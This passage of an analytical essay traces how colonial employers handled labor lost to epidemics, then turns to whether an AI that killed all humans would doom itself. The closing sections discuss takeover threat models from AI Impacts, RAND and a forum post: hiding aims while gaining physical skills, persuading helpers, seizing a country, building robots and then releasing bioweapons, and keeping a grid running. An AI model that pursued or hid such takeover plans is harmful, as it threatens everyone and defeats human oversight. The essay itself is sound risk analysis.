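The population kept falling after 1581, which explains a little more of the rise in the quota. By the high estimates that Newson reports, the central plateau lost an average of about 3.4 percent of its people a year between 1532 and 1608. At that rate it would have lost 57 percent between 1575 and 1600, and the quota would have had to rise to 4.7 percent to supply as many workers. Some communities must have lost more than the average, and they may be the ones where officials demanded 10 percent. Deaths can therefore account for a little more than a doubling of the quota. The rest probably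 reflects rising demand, as the number of Spanish employers grew, and the loss of men who had left for paid jobs elsewhere.

Officials were also slow to accept that the population had fallen. *Paying Tribute for the Dead* (Hughes, 2023) describes how administrators tried to collect the old amounts of tribute from a much smaller population after the epidemic. Survivors across the colony protested that they were paying for the dead and demanded new censuses.

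The heavier quotas did not stop the draft's decline. In 1601 the viceroy's government changed the rules so that draftees reported to a local labor market and chose their own employer. The number who turned up kept falling, and rural wages rose substantially. By 1632, when the Crown abolished the draft outside the mining districts, the draft was supplying almost no workers to farms in the Valley of Mexico.

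### The mita and the burden on survivors

Peru's mita grew out of an Inca system, the mit'a, under which most men worked close to home and miners served for only a month. Francisco de Toledo, who became viceroy in 1569, turned it into a system for sending workers to distant mines. He could do so partly because the Crown was finally getting control of the conquerors and their heirs. *Colonial Organization of Mine Labour in Charcas (Present-Day Bolivia) and Its Consequences* dates the decline of the local Spanish lords to his arrival.

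Toledo's rules of 1573 set a quota of one man in seven for communities in sixteen districts. By 1578 the yearly draft for Potosí was slightly more than 14,000 men. Officials divided them into three groups, and each group worked for one week and rested for two. About 2,200 more men a year went to the mercury mines at Huancavelica.

A quota like this becomes much harder to bear if it stays the same when people die. Suppose a group of villages has 700 men and owes 100 of them each year. Each man serves one year in seven, and 600 are at home to farm. If half the men die, each survivor serves two years in seven, and only 250 are left at home, 58 percent fewer than before. If two-thirds die, each survivor serves three years in seven. In general, if a fraction *s* of the men survives, 1/(7*s*) of the survivors are at the mines each year.

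These are realistic losses. An observer reported in 1609 that the districts sending men to the mines had only a half or a third of their 1581 population.

When men fled, the draft fell harder on those who stayed. A man who moved to another community became a forastero, an outsider, and by Spanish law and custom owed neither tribute nor draft labor. Suppose 100 of the 350 survivors in the example leave. The other 250 must still supply 100 men, or 40 percent of those left, which gives each of them more reason to leave too. Abad and Maurer report that by 1590 people commonly moved to avoid the draft. Some parents baptized their sons as girls, because only males had to serve, and the odd sex ratios in their surveys puzzled the viceroys.

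In practice the mines did not get their full quota. In 1610 a quarter of Potosí's draftees paid cash instead of working, about 5 percent paid part of the obligation in cash, and almost 9 percent failed to appear. Newson writes that the draft supplied 13,000 men a year at its height but only 3,000 by the end of the eighteenth century, mainly because of population decline. The actual burden on the survivors was therefore between one year in seven and the much higher figures in the example. Villages also had to raise money for the cash payments by selling crops or renting out land.

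Historians disagree about how much Potosí depended on drafted workers. Abad and Maurer put draftees at only 22 percent of its workforce in 1603, whereas Newson calls the mita, the labor draft, the mines' dominant source of labor to the end of the eighteenth century. An anonymous report from 1603 helps to explain the disagreement. It listed 4,000 draftees and 600 hired workers inside the mines, and the reverse in the refineries. Most of the draftees in the mines carried ore. Monteiro points out that many of the hired workers were also draftees, earning extra money during their two weeks of rest. Counting only those working under the draft on a given day therefore leaves out hired workers whom the draft had brought to Potosí.

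Like encomenderos on Hispaniola with expiring grants, the mine owners had little reason to look after these workers. Each man would leave within a year, and his village would bear the loss if the work ruined his health.

### Whether scarcity leads to force or to higher wages

Economists have long disagreed about what employers do when workers become scarce. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity encourages coercion. When land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers can command high wages, which leave little for the landowner. Forcing people to work takes trouble and money, so employers wouldn't do it if wages were low, but the higher the wage, the more they save by using force.

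Michael Postan and John Habakkuk, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued the reverse. When labor is scarce, employers try to lure away each other's workers, and a worker who runs away can easily find another job or some empty land. This makes workers more expensive to guard.

Both arguments fit a simple inequality. Let *w* be the wage of a free worker, *k* the cost of keeping a forced one alive, and *c* the cost of catching and guarding him. Force pays when

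*w* − *k* > *c*.

Scarcity raises *w*, as Domar said, but it also raises *c*. If *w* rises from 10 to 20 pesos while *k* stays at 5 and *c* rises from 3 to 8, the gain from using force rises from 2 pesos to 7. If *c* rises to 18 instead, the employer would do better to pay the wage.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky worked this out more fully in 2011. In their model, an employer can spend money on force to make refusing the job worse for the worker. He can then get the same effort for less pay, so force is most valuable to an employer who wants a lot of effort. When workers are scarce, less gets produced and prices rise. Each worker's effort is then worth more, and employers use more force to get it. This is Domar's effect. But scarcity can also improve workers' alternatives, which makes a lot of effort more expensive to get, so employers settle for less of it and have less use for force.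 Which effect is larger depends on how much prices and alternatives change.

Evidence from outside the Americas shows that Domar's effect can be the stronger one. *Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) compares parts of the Baltic region that lost different numbers of people in three plagues between 1605 and 1712. It uses thousands of labor contracts from Estonia to measure how much work landlords required of their serfs, and finds that labor scarcity substantially increased coercion.

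Mexico saw both effects. Officials first responded to the epidemic of 1576–81 with more force, by raising the draft quotas. Employers who could not get enough draftees then began hiring workers through private contracts at higher wages. People could avoid the draft by going to the towns, the big farms or the northern mines. Zacatecas was beyond the legal range of the draft and had almost no local population, so its mine owners had to attract people from hundreds of miles away. They let miners keep some or all of the ore they dug above a daily quota.

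Ore shares mattered because mine owners could not easily tell how hard someone was working underground. In 1759 Pedro Romero de Terreros got permission to draft up to a tenth of the men within 30 miles of his mines at Real del Monte. The draftees were good enough for digging tunnels, where an overseer only had to check that each man had filled ten bags with rock. Running the mine took more skill and motivation, and the skilled workers refused to work alongside forced ones. Romero stopped using draftees soon after the mine opened.

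In Peru the Crown changed the calculation by paying much of *c* itself. Officials and village chiefs rounded up draftees and supplied them to mine owners as cheap labor. The Crown was willing to do this because it took a share of the silver. It could also adapt a system left by the Incas, in a region that still had many people. This probably explains why the mita survived until 1812, long after Mexico's farm draft had disappeared, even though workers were scarce in both places.

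The Crown had its own reasons for weakening the encomenderos and restricting forced labor, so its laws could also explain the shift to wages, but Newson thinks they mostly confirmed changes that were already happening. She describes the move from encomienda to draft labor to free labor as a gradual adjustment to a shrinking supply of workers, which happened only where profits were high enough to pay for it. In Chile, Venezuela and Paraguay, where demand for labor was lower, encomenderos kept using forced labor through much of the colonial period.

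Some of the better evidence that labor scarcity had helped Mexican workers comes from the period when the population grew again. From the eighteenth century, more people competed for land and jobs, so employers could pay less and no longer needed to offer advances or plots of land to keep workers. Newson finds that rural living standards fell.

Wage labor was not always very free, even when workers were scarce. The Crown increasingly demanded tribute in cash, which people often had to earn from Spaniards, and the law let officials punish vagrants. The encomienda had nearly disappeared from central Mexico within fifty years of the conquest, but *Labor Scarcity, Land Tenure, and Historical Legacy* points out that the Spaniards replaced it with other ways of controlling land and labor. Scarcity made it harder to keep workers by force, so it became more useful to control the land they might otherwise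 have farmed.

### Why enslaved Africans went to the coasts more than the mines

The Spaniards also replaced lost workers with enslaved Africans, mostly in places where hardly any Indigenous people were left. On Peru's coast, enslaved Africans worked on sugar plantations and wine estates, and in the 1550s half of the viceroyalty's slaves lived in Lima. Sugar planters around Veracruz, on Mexico's Gulf coast, were using enslaved Africans by about 1530. By 1686 the province of Cartagena, on the coast of modern Colombia, had more slaves than Indigenous people.

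Enslaved Africans were much less common in Mexico's silver mines. Around 1600, Africans made up about 6 percent of mine workers in Zacatecas and 10 percent in Parral, according to Abad and Maurer. Monteiro puts slaves at 13.8 percent of workers across the northern mines, free workers at more than 68 percent, and draftees at 17.7 percent. The figures differ slightly, but slaves were a small minority in both accounts.

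Price was one reason. In the early seventeenth century an adult male slave cost about three to five years of a free worker's wages. If feeding, clothing and guarding him cost half a free worker's wage each year, and he did as much work as a free man, his owner would save half a year's wages annually and take six to ten years to recover the purchase price.

More generally, if the price is *P* years' wages, upkeep is a fraction *k* of the wage, and the slave does a fraction *e* of a free man's work, the owner breaks even after

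*T* = *P* / (*e* − *k*) years.

The time an owner needs to break even depends heavily on how much work the slave does. Mine owners generally found slaves less productive than free miners, who worked for a share of the ore. If a slave does 80 percent as much work, the owner needs more than thirteen years to break even, and the slave may die before then. If one in eight slaves dies each year, the average slave works for about eight years, and the owner only breaks even in the first example, before counting any interest on his money.

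Abad and Maurer write that Africans died in Peru's highland mines at much higher rates than Indigenous workers, which would have made them a particularly bad investment. Monteiro is more cautious and describes their vulnerability as a common belief of the time.

On the coast, so few free workers remained that buying slaves compared better with hiring. Suppose scarcity doubled the local wage while a slave's price and upkeep stayed the same. The price would then equal two years' wages instead of four, and upkeep would be a quarter of the wage instead of half, so the owner would get his money back in under three years. Where there was nobody to hire, a planter had to choose between buying slaves and leaving his land idle. The gold mines of New Granada (in modern Colombia) also lacked local workers, because of Indigenous resistance, and came to rely on slaves.

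Portugal's revolt against Spain in 1640 showed how much the demand for slaves depended on the supply of other workers. Portuguese merchants had been the main suppliers of slaves to Spanish America, but Spain cut them off after the revolt. Mexican buyers never rebuilt the trade, although the price of a slave in Mexico had fallen from 13 years of farm wages to just over five by 1640, and fell below two by 1750. Mexico's Indigenous population was growing again, so landowners could hire other workers. In Peru, where the Indigenous population was still shrinking and coastal farming was more profitable, buyers found new suppliers, and imports partly recovered after 1690.

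## Brazil and New England: replacing workers, or wanting only their land

Brazil's sugar planters also lost much of their Indigenous workforce to disease, yet the number of sugar mills grew nearly sixfold between 1570 and 1629. The planters could replace the dead, first with Indians from farther inland and later with enslaved Africans. The English settlers of New England had less need to replace the dead because they had come for land. One of their leaders thanked God when smallpox emptied that land of its Indigenous inhabitants.

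### The first workers on Brazil's sugar estates

The first Portuguese traders in Brazil paid Indians in goods to supply brazilwood, a dyewood. Sugar needed much more labor. By the 1540s colonists were building engenhos (sugar mills and their estates) along the coast. In *A Commonwealth Within Itself*, Schwartz (2005) describes a harvest that ran from about August to May, during which the mills operated eighteen to twenty hours a day. Once the industry had developed, a typical engenho had 60 to 70 slaves of its own and also used the slaves of nearby cane farmers, for a total of about 100 or 120 workers.

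Indians would not do this work for trade goods. They also refused wages, or asked for things the Portuguese were reluctant to hand over, such as firearms. Among the Tupinambá and many other groups, farming was women's work and the men refused to do it. Colonists therefore turned to slavery, partly by "ransoming" captives whom Indians had taken in war and keeping them as slaves. The Jesuits, a Catholic missionary order, opposed this and offered workers from the villages they ran. They said they could supply 400 to 500 people a month at 400 réis each (réis were the Portuguese unit of account), but the colonists usually failed to pay.

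In the 1570s the Portuguese writer Pero de Magalhães Gândavo promised poor readers that any colonist who acquired slaves could live off them, because some would hunt and fish while others grew crops. He added that many colonists owned 200 or 300 slaves. Most of these slaves were Indians, according to *The Entradas of Bahia of the Sixteenth Century* (Metcalf, 2015).

By then the coast had been through smallpox and measles, which struck between 1559 and 1563. According to a Jesuit account that Metcalf cites, the smallpox epidemic of 1562 killed 30,000 people within two or three months. The number is round, and nobody had counted the population beforehand. But the Jesuit José de Anchieta was plainly shocked. He wrote from Bahia in 1564 that nobody had believed "so many people would ever be used up". *A wasted generation* (1986), a history of the Indian laborers on Bahia's sugar estates, opens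 with his words. Survivors fled inland and took the diseases with them.

Even so, the sugar industry employed few people compared with the number dying. Brazil had 60 mills in 1570, which needed 6,000 to 7,200 workers at 100 to 120 each. The epidemic of 1562 may have killed more than four times that many people. Planters could keep their mills running if they could reach even a modest number of survivors.

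To replace workers, the Portuguese sent raiding columns into the backlands and moved groups of Indians from one province to another. Metcalf finds that Indian slavery expanded dramatically after 1570, although Gândavo described the coast around the colonies as largely empty of Indians. Traders of mixed Portuguese and Indian descent, called mamelucos, led expeditions inland and brought thousands of people back to the plantations.

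Schwartz assembled these mill counts from the reports of observers, who sometimes contradicted one another. The growth rates follow from the counts.

| Year | Sugar mills in Brazil | Average growth per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1570 | 60 | |
| 1583 | 120 | 5.5% |
| 1612 | 192 | 1.6% |
| 1629 | 346 | 3.5% |

Growth was fastest soon after the epidemics, when most of the workers were still Indians and a lasting labor shortage should have shown up. But other things were helping the industry grow. The price of white sugar at the mill in Bahia roughly tripled between 1570 and 1613, new mills paid no tithe for ten years, and after about 1610 a cheaper kind of mill with three upright rollers let less wealthy colonists into the business. The counts show that the deaths did not stop the industry from growing, but it might have grown faster without them.

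### Whether the epidemics brought in the Africans

The timing of the shift to African slavery in Brazil only loosely fits the usual explanation, that Africans replaced Indians who had died. Duarte Coelho, the lord proprietor of Pernambuco, asked the king for permission to import enslaved Africans in 1542, seventeen years before the epidemics began. After the epidemics, planters were slow to switch. At Engenho Sergipe, a large estate in Bahia, Africans made up 7 percent of the workforce in 1574 and over 37 percent in 1591. By 1638 the whole workforce was African or Afro-Brazilian. In Pernambuco, about two-thirds of the sugar workers were still Indian in 1580.

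Engenho Sergipe may not be typical. It had belonged to Mem de Sá, a governor of Brazil, and by 1638 it belonged to the Jesuits, who had campaigned against enslaving Indians and were unlikely to keep Indian slaves. In 1652, 25 of the 83 adult slaves on a Benedictine estate near Rio de Janeiro were still Indians.

Disease could still have driven the change gradually, because it kept coming back. Smallpox returned in the 1580s and 1590s, and a woman in Pernambuco testified in 1594 that it had killed many of her slaves. A planter who expected more epidemics had little reason to spend years teaching an Indian to boil sugar. Africans were more likely to survive. Many had probably already had smallpox, which leaves survivors immune, and Monteiro counts Africans' resistance to the recurring epidemics among the main advantages planters saw in them.

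Ambrósio Fernandes Brandão, a colonist who wrote about Brazil in 1618, said that smallpox and measles generally reached the Indians through enslaved Africans shipped from the Congo and elsewhere. If he was right, planters who bought Africans to replace Indians who had died were also helping to kill the remaining Indians, which increased the planters' need for Africans.

Prices give some idea of how much better an investment an African had to be. In 1572, Engenho Sergipe valued an African worker at 25,000 réis and an Indian with similar skills at about 9,000. Let *P* be the price of a slave, *d* the fraction of such slaves who die or escape each year, and *r* the yearly interest on the money. Each year of a slave's work then costs the owner roughly

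*P* × (*d* + *r*),

leaving out food and guarding. Estevão Pereira, a Jesuit who managed Engenho Sergipe, wrote in 1635 that it had to replace at least five dead slaves a year. (He was defending himself against charges of mismanagement, so he had a motive to make costs look high.) On an estate with 65 slaves, that would be one in thirteen.

Ignoring interest, an African costs about 1,900 réis a year at that rate. An Indian costs the same if about one in five dies or escapes each year. But if the planter borrows at 6.25 percent, the rate religious institutions offered their safest customers, the Indian remains cheaper until losses reach about one in three. At 20 percent, losses would have to exceed one in two before the African became cheaper. Higher interest adds more to the cost of the African because more of that cost comes at the start.

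This helps explain why the change took half a century. The early planters were short of money, and Schwartz treats their long reliance on Indians as a sign of that shortage. They got land by grant and workers by capture, both for little cash, and their estates grew in value. Merchants then lent them money against future sugar. The work of enslaved Indians thus helped planters pay for the Africans who replaced them.

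Flight and resistance also made Indian workers more expensive. Indians enslaved near home could run back to people they knew, and the Portuguese had to spend money to overcome armed opposition to their raids inland. Africans had no home to reach on that side of the ocean, though they too ran away, often enough that slaveowners had to help pay for armed parties to hunt them and attack the settlements they founded.

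Planters also believed that Africans were stronger and better workers, though it is hard to tell how much of this was true. Some of the first Africans on the estates were specialists who had probably made sugar on Madeira or São Tomé, Portuguese islands in the Atlantic, and their skill may have influenced planters' opinions of Africans generally. The 1572 prices are for workers with similar skills, so skill alone does not explain the gap. Ignoring interest, if an African did a third more work in a year, the loss rate at which he became the better buy would fall from one in five to about one in six.

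*First slavery* (1986), a companion study of the change from Indian to African slaves, quotes Sebastião da Rocha Pitta, who wrote in 1720 that among enslaved Indians "so many die that even at the lowest price they are expensive". He blamed the deaths on captivity and forced daily labor. The low price of Indian workers was therefore misleading in Brazil, much as it had been for the captives whom Spanish raiders brought to Hispaniola.

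The Jesuit campaign had some effect, mainly on the law. King Sebastião declared the Indians of Brazil free in 1570, and the Crown legislated again in 1595 and 1609, which suggests that colonists were ignoring the 1570 law. The largest inland raids that Metcalf describes came after it. Still, the campaign probably encouraged planters to buy Africans, because Indian slaves were worth less if a court might free them. Few people objected to African slavery. Manuel da Nóbrega, a leading Jesuit, had himself proposed in 1549 that ten slaves farm and fish for the order's college in Bahia.

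None of this would have mattered much if planters had been unable to buy enslaved Africans. Portuguese traders had been buying slaves in West Africa since the fifteenth century. According to estimates Metcalf cites, the early Atlantic trade carried about 4,500 people a year between 1516 and 1521, before Brazil had much of a sugar industry. Two years of trade at that level could have supplied the workers for all 60 mills that existed in 1570. The Spanish Crown limited slave imports through contracts with particular traders, but generally any Portuguese subject who could fit out a ship could join the trade to Brazil. Monteiro thinks this is why so many kinds of buyer there could afford slaves. The Portuguese Crown also preferred African slavery because it could tax the trade.

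Planters also replaced workers who were not dying in the epidemics, which is the best evidence that the change did not depend on epidemics. Early mills employed as many as twenty free white men, including carpenters, blacksmiths and the sugar masters who controlled the boiling. In 1548 the manager of Engenho São Jorge, in the south, reported that using an African sugar master saved the 30,000 réis a year he would have paid a man from Madeira. That yearly wage was more than the price of an African worker at Engenho Sergipe in 1572. Over the next century planters gave most of the skilled jobs to slaves and freedmen because they cost less. By 1670 Engenho Sergipe's clerks had almost stopped recording workers' race, since nearly all the workers were Black or of mixed descent.

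Historians disagree about whether disease doomed Indian slavery. Metcalf disputes Luiz Felipe de Alencastro's argument that epidemics, the organization of Indian societies and the power of Portuguese merchant houses prevented a lasting trade in Indian slaves. She points to the raids from Bahia and Pernambuco, and to later ones in São Paulo, the inland mining regions and the Amazon. *A wasted generation* calls the change from Indian to African slaves gradual and "never inevitable".

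Deaths alone probably did not end Indian slavery, since Metcalf shows that colonists kept capturing Indians in places where they were still dying. The epidemics seem to have made Indian workers more expensive and less reliable, which gave planters a reason to switch to enslaved Africans. High sugar prices and a well-supplied slave trade then allowed planters to afford the switch. Without the epidemics, Indians might have remained cheaper for longer, but Coelho's request and the fate of the white artisans suggest that colonists would have brought in large numbers of Africans anyway.

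### New England's settlers and the smallpox of 1633–34

John Winthrop, a founder of the Massachusetts Bay Colony, was its governor until the spring of 1634. That May he wrote to Sir Nathaniel Rich, a member of Parliament who was organizing a colony in the Caribbean. In the letter, which the Massachusetts Historical Society has published as *John Winthrop to Sir Nathaniel Rich*, he said that the natives were nearly all dead of smallpox, "so as the Lord hathe cleared our title to what we possess". By "title" he meant the colonists' legal right to the land, which the natives who had died could no longer dispute.

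Winthrop made the same point in July in *John Winthrop to Sir Simonds D'Ewes*, a letter to another English sympathizer. He wrote that smallpox had killed most of the Indians for 300 miles. Fewer than fifty remained near the colony, and they had put themselves under English protection and agreed to stay within certain limits.

Columbus had told his king that the deaths on Hispaniola were costing him an income. Winthrop mentioned no such loss, and the rest of his letter to Rich suggests why. He estimated that more than 4,000 English people lived in the colony, of whom only two or three adults and about as many children had died in the past year. The colonists did their own farming and expected to have twenty plows at work the following year. Newcomers arrived from England every year and supplied what the colony lacked in exchange for cattle, boards, fencing and smiths' work. Six more ships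 had just arrived with passengers and livestock, and the colonists had started a new settlement twenty miles to the north.

Winthrop was writing to influential men in England and wanted the colony to look healthy and secure, so he may have exaggerated how few Indians were left and how little trouble they would be. He also had not planned the deaths he described, so his letters show that a colonist could welcome an epidemic, but not that he would have started one.

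Some of the English did have a use for living Indians. The letter to Rich also describes a deadly quarrel between two groups of colonists over trade on the Kennebec River, in what is now Maine. Plymouth, a neighboring English colony, had set up trading houses there and in three other places, and these houses depended on Indians to bring in furs. Traders therefore lost suppliers when Indians died, unlike farmers who wanted the Indians' fields.

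### Exploiting people, or removing them from the land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe built a general theory on this difference. Colonizers who live off a people's labor depend on enough of those people surviving. When settlers come to stay and want the land for themselves, the people already living there are in the way. Wolfe called the second pattern settler colonialism and said that it follows a "logic of elimination", breaking up native societies and building a new society on the land it takes from them.

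Settlers can eliminate a native people by killing them, driving them away, or absorbing them until they no longer exist as a separate society with a claim to the land. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, says that elimination has sometimes taken the form of genocide but is distinct from it. Wolfe's followers treat settler colonialism as a lasting structure, so they would look for elimination in laws and institutions long after the first wars and epidemics.

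On this theory, an epidemic can ruin colonizers who need local workers but help those who want only land. A mine owner on Hispaniola lost his miners, while Winthrop gained a clearer title to land in New England.

A common objection is that settlers often wanted both land and labor. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, points out that settlers frequently exploited native workers instead of simply removing them, and that officials in colonies built on native labor also killed on a huge scale. His examples include the genocide of the Herero, Nama and San in German South West Africa, now Namibia. Wolfe associated the colonization of Africa mainly with labor, but Robin Kelley, a historian of Black politics, replies that settlers there wanted the land as well, according to the summary in Verso Books' *Forum on Patrick Wolfe* (2017).

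New England's history supports the objection. In 1637, three years after Winthrop's letters, the English fought the Pequot, a people of what is now Connecticut. They captured and sold several hundred women and children, according to Commonplace's *Indian Slavery in New England*, a review of a book by the historian Margaret Newell. In 1641, Massachusetts became the first English colony to legalize slavery. Ohio State University's *Brethren by Nature* (2023), Newell's own account of her book, says colonists' desire for slaves shaped the region's major wars with Indians. When the wars stopped supplying captives, colonists used the courts to control Indians' labor, or imported enslaved Indians from Florida and the Carolinas.

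Newell writes in *The Changing Nature of Indian Slavery in New England, 1670–1720* that Native Americans made up the great majority of the people Europeans enslaved in the Americas before 1700. The smallpox that pleased Winthrop in 1634 therefore killed people whom his fellow colonists would soon have wanted as servants and slaves.

Colonists in Brazil also wanted both land and workers. Mem de Sá's military campaigns destroyed native peoples around the bay at Bahia, and the Crown then granted the land to colonists, some of whom built sugar mills on it. The destruction of these peoples gave planters fields but also deprived them of potential workers.

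Schayegh notes that Wolfe did not treat the difference as absolute, and that his colleague Lorenzo Veracini thought the two forms were intertwined in every real colony. The objection makes it hard to sort whole colonies into two kinds, but it weakens the distinction between the motives much less, since one person can have both. A settler may want an Indian's field more than the Indian's labor, and then change his mind when he has more fields than he can work.

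### What the deaths cost the conqueror

In the terms used earlier for the self-defeating case, *G* is what an agent gains from mass death and *L* is what it loses. Land was a large part of *G* in both Brazil and New England. The labor part of *L* depends on how many of the dead the conqueror wanted as workers, and on how quickly and cheaply he could replace them. Suppose the deaths leave *n* jobs empty, a year's work in each is worth *v*, finding a replacement takes *t* years, and the replacement costs *c* more than the original worker. Then, roughly,

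*L* = *n* × (*v* × *t* + *c*).

In 1634, *n* was close to zero for Winthrop's colony, so the difficulty of replacing Indian workers hardly mattered. For a Brazilian planter *n* was large, and the outcome depended on *t* and *c*.

Delay probably cost planters more than high prices did. A royal official reported in 1591 that Pernambuco's mills averaged 6,000 arrobas of sugar a year, worth about 800 réis each. With 110 workers to a mill, that was almost 44,000 réis of sugar per worker before expenses. At 1572 prices, an African cost 16,000 réis more than an Indian. If a mill lost 30 workers, replacing them immediately with Africans would cost an extra 480,000 réis, while leaving the jobs empty for a year could lose up to 1.3 million réis of sugar. The actual loss would be smaller, because an idle mill burns less firewood and the remaining workers can take over some of the work. But a planter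 with credit and a slave ship in port had good reason to pay the higher price. The Spaniards on Hispaniola wanted workers just as badly but had to wait years for ships to come directly from Africa.

It also mattered where the replacements came from. Indians brought into the colony from the Brazilian interior were vulnerable to the same diseases, so raiders had to keep bringing more. Africans and English settlers came from populations that the American epidemics had not destroyed. Such a dependable supply protected the colonizer from the consequences of the deaths and gave him less reason to prevent them. Monteiro observes that slaveowners were especially careless about feeding and clothing their slaves while the Atlantic trade offered new ones at attractive prices.

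Both colonies brought in new workers from elsewhere. An AI that killed everyone would have no one left to bring in, so it would need robots to do the work.

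## Whether killing everyone would be suicide for an AI

The argument's second premise, that mass death removes labor faster than the agent can replace it, looks strongest if an AI kills every human at once. The AI's survival would then depend on how long its machines kept working unattended and how soon it could learn to maintain them.

### Why AI Impacts expects the AI to die too

AI Impacts begins with electricity. Power plants and power lines need people to run them, and they contain many parts that can break. Someone has to replace a broken part, and someone else has to make the replacement, so even an AI that could run every control room would eventually need factories.

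The GPUs (graphics processing units) that do most of the computing for AI also wear out. AI Impacts gives them a working life of about five to seven years. New ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are spread around the world, so an AI that seized the factories in one country would still be missing most of the chain. It could not rely on manuals either, because much of the engineers' skill is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. Other organizations have found this knowledge hard to copy even though they could try to hire people who had it, and an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to hire.

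A very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but it could not be sure until it had tried. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on skills it had never tested.

AI Impacts argues that people would probably notice if an AI practiced surviving without them beforehand. It is hard to tell whether a very intelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or running its own power grid. People might ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), but AI Impacts thinks the danger of such a request would be obvious.

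This reply assumes the AI would have to practice in secret. Companies want machines that can do factory work and repairs, and may well pay for AI systems to learn these jobs. An AI could then get much of its practice openly, one job at a time, without anyone asking it to show that it could survive alone.

The AI could also enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, and learn from them. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks it would be difficult, because the AI would need the cooperation of people in many countries, probably with very different beliefs, rather than a small group it had picked. It would also have to keep those people alive while it learned, as the mine owners at Potosí had to keep at least some of their miners alive.

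Some critics call the scenario inconsistent because an AI that could kill eight billion people in the same second would be so far beyond today's systems that it would surely have made itself independent of human workers already. It might have, but that takes a different ability. A weapon has to work only once, while a power grid needs thousands of ordinary jobs done correctly every week. An AI's skill with weapons is some evidence that it could run a grid, but not proof.

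A commenter on AI Impacts' post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and found the question of how much longer interesting. But the commenter objected that the post didn't work through the problem from the AI's side, and so missed obvious ways to reduce the difficulties.

### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. It did not cover whether an AI would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this using nuclear war,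 pandemics and climate change, three dangers often called existential.

They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They considered a pandemic a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but far more powerful greenhouse gases might if an AI could get them manufactured in huge quantities without anyone stopping it.

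Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support. According to Scientific American, the last requirement exists because society would start to collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to take further action to kill the survivors.

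In a pandemic, isolated communities would shut themselves off, so the AI would have to find and kill them while its own maintainers were dying. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's prediction that, after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". In this scenario, the AI's dependence on people could save some of them even if the AI didn't mind dying, because it would stop working before it had killed everyone.

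The greenhouse gas scenario is different because The Sociable lists only three requirements for it, and surviving without people is not one of them. This is probably because the gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped. An AI that did not care about its own survival could therefore kill everyone this way while still depending completely on people. Only the fourth premise, that the agent cares enough about its own future to hold back, would protect anyone in this scenario.

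Critics who work on existential risk replied that RAND's team had tried to guess the methods of something much more intelligent than themselves. They saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three dangers RAND had picked. They also thought RAND had used the wrong threshold, since those who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. Their example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. Once an AI had control, they argued, it could cause extinction by any method and as slowly as it liked.

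This is a good objection to RAND's reassuring tone, but a weaker one to the suicide argument. The Dutch who surrendered were still alive and able to work. An AI that took control in the same way would also keep its workforce, and it would have no need to kill anyone until it had replacements. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on an online forum, describes this sequence: the AI takes over a country, builds robots that can maintain its infrastructure, and only then releases biological weapons. By then it no longer depends on people, so killing them would not be suicide.

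Today's systems seem to be some way from starting that sequence. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that they could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Although Axios notes that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously by themselves, systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. An AI would need those abilities to gain power over people, but it would need different ones, most of them physical, to live without people.

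### What would stop working first

The power would probably fail within a day if no person or machine took over the operators' work. SDStaff Una, a power-plant specialist who writes under that name for the column The Straight Dope, answered a reader's joking question about how long the electricity would last if zombies took over. The careful answer drew on months spent in control rooms and on interviews with plant operators.

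Coal plants would be among the first to stop. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold between eight hours' supply and a little over a day's. Someone in the control room also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Gas plants need less attention but rely on pressure in the pipelines. Nuclear plants have fuel for more than a year, but eventually something would require an operator.

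| Type of plant | How long it might run with nobody there | What it could do with a small crew and time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many would stop within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days on its coal pile, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Not much longer, since most plants store little or no gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more before refueling |
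| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wore out |

The grid would fail sooner than many of the plants connected to it. Generators have to match demand constantly, and when a large plant drops out, the imbalance can shut down others. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 North American power plants went down within a few hours, even though operators were working to prevent it. SDStaff Una guesses that with no operators, scattered blackouts would start after four to six hours, and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. The writer Alan Weisman told Scientific American that power would be one of the first things to fail, because many plants have safety switches that turn them off when nobody is monitoring them.

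SDStaff Una wrote when coal supplied about half of American electricity. It now supplies much less, so the exact timetable is out of date. More importantly, Una imagined empty control rooms, but an AI that had just killed everyone might have taken over the control systems first, in which case it could respond to many of the alarms itself.

It could also do what Una says human operators would do if they had some warning. They would cut off areas that no longer needed power, turn off unimportant alarms, and split the grid into separate islands so that one failure didn't spread to the rest. In 2003, operators saved an island in western New York that carried nearly 6,000 megawatts and used it to restart the rest of the grid days later.

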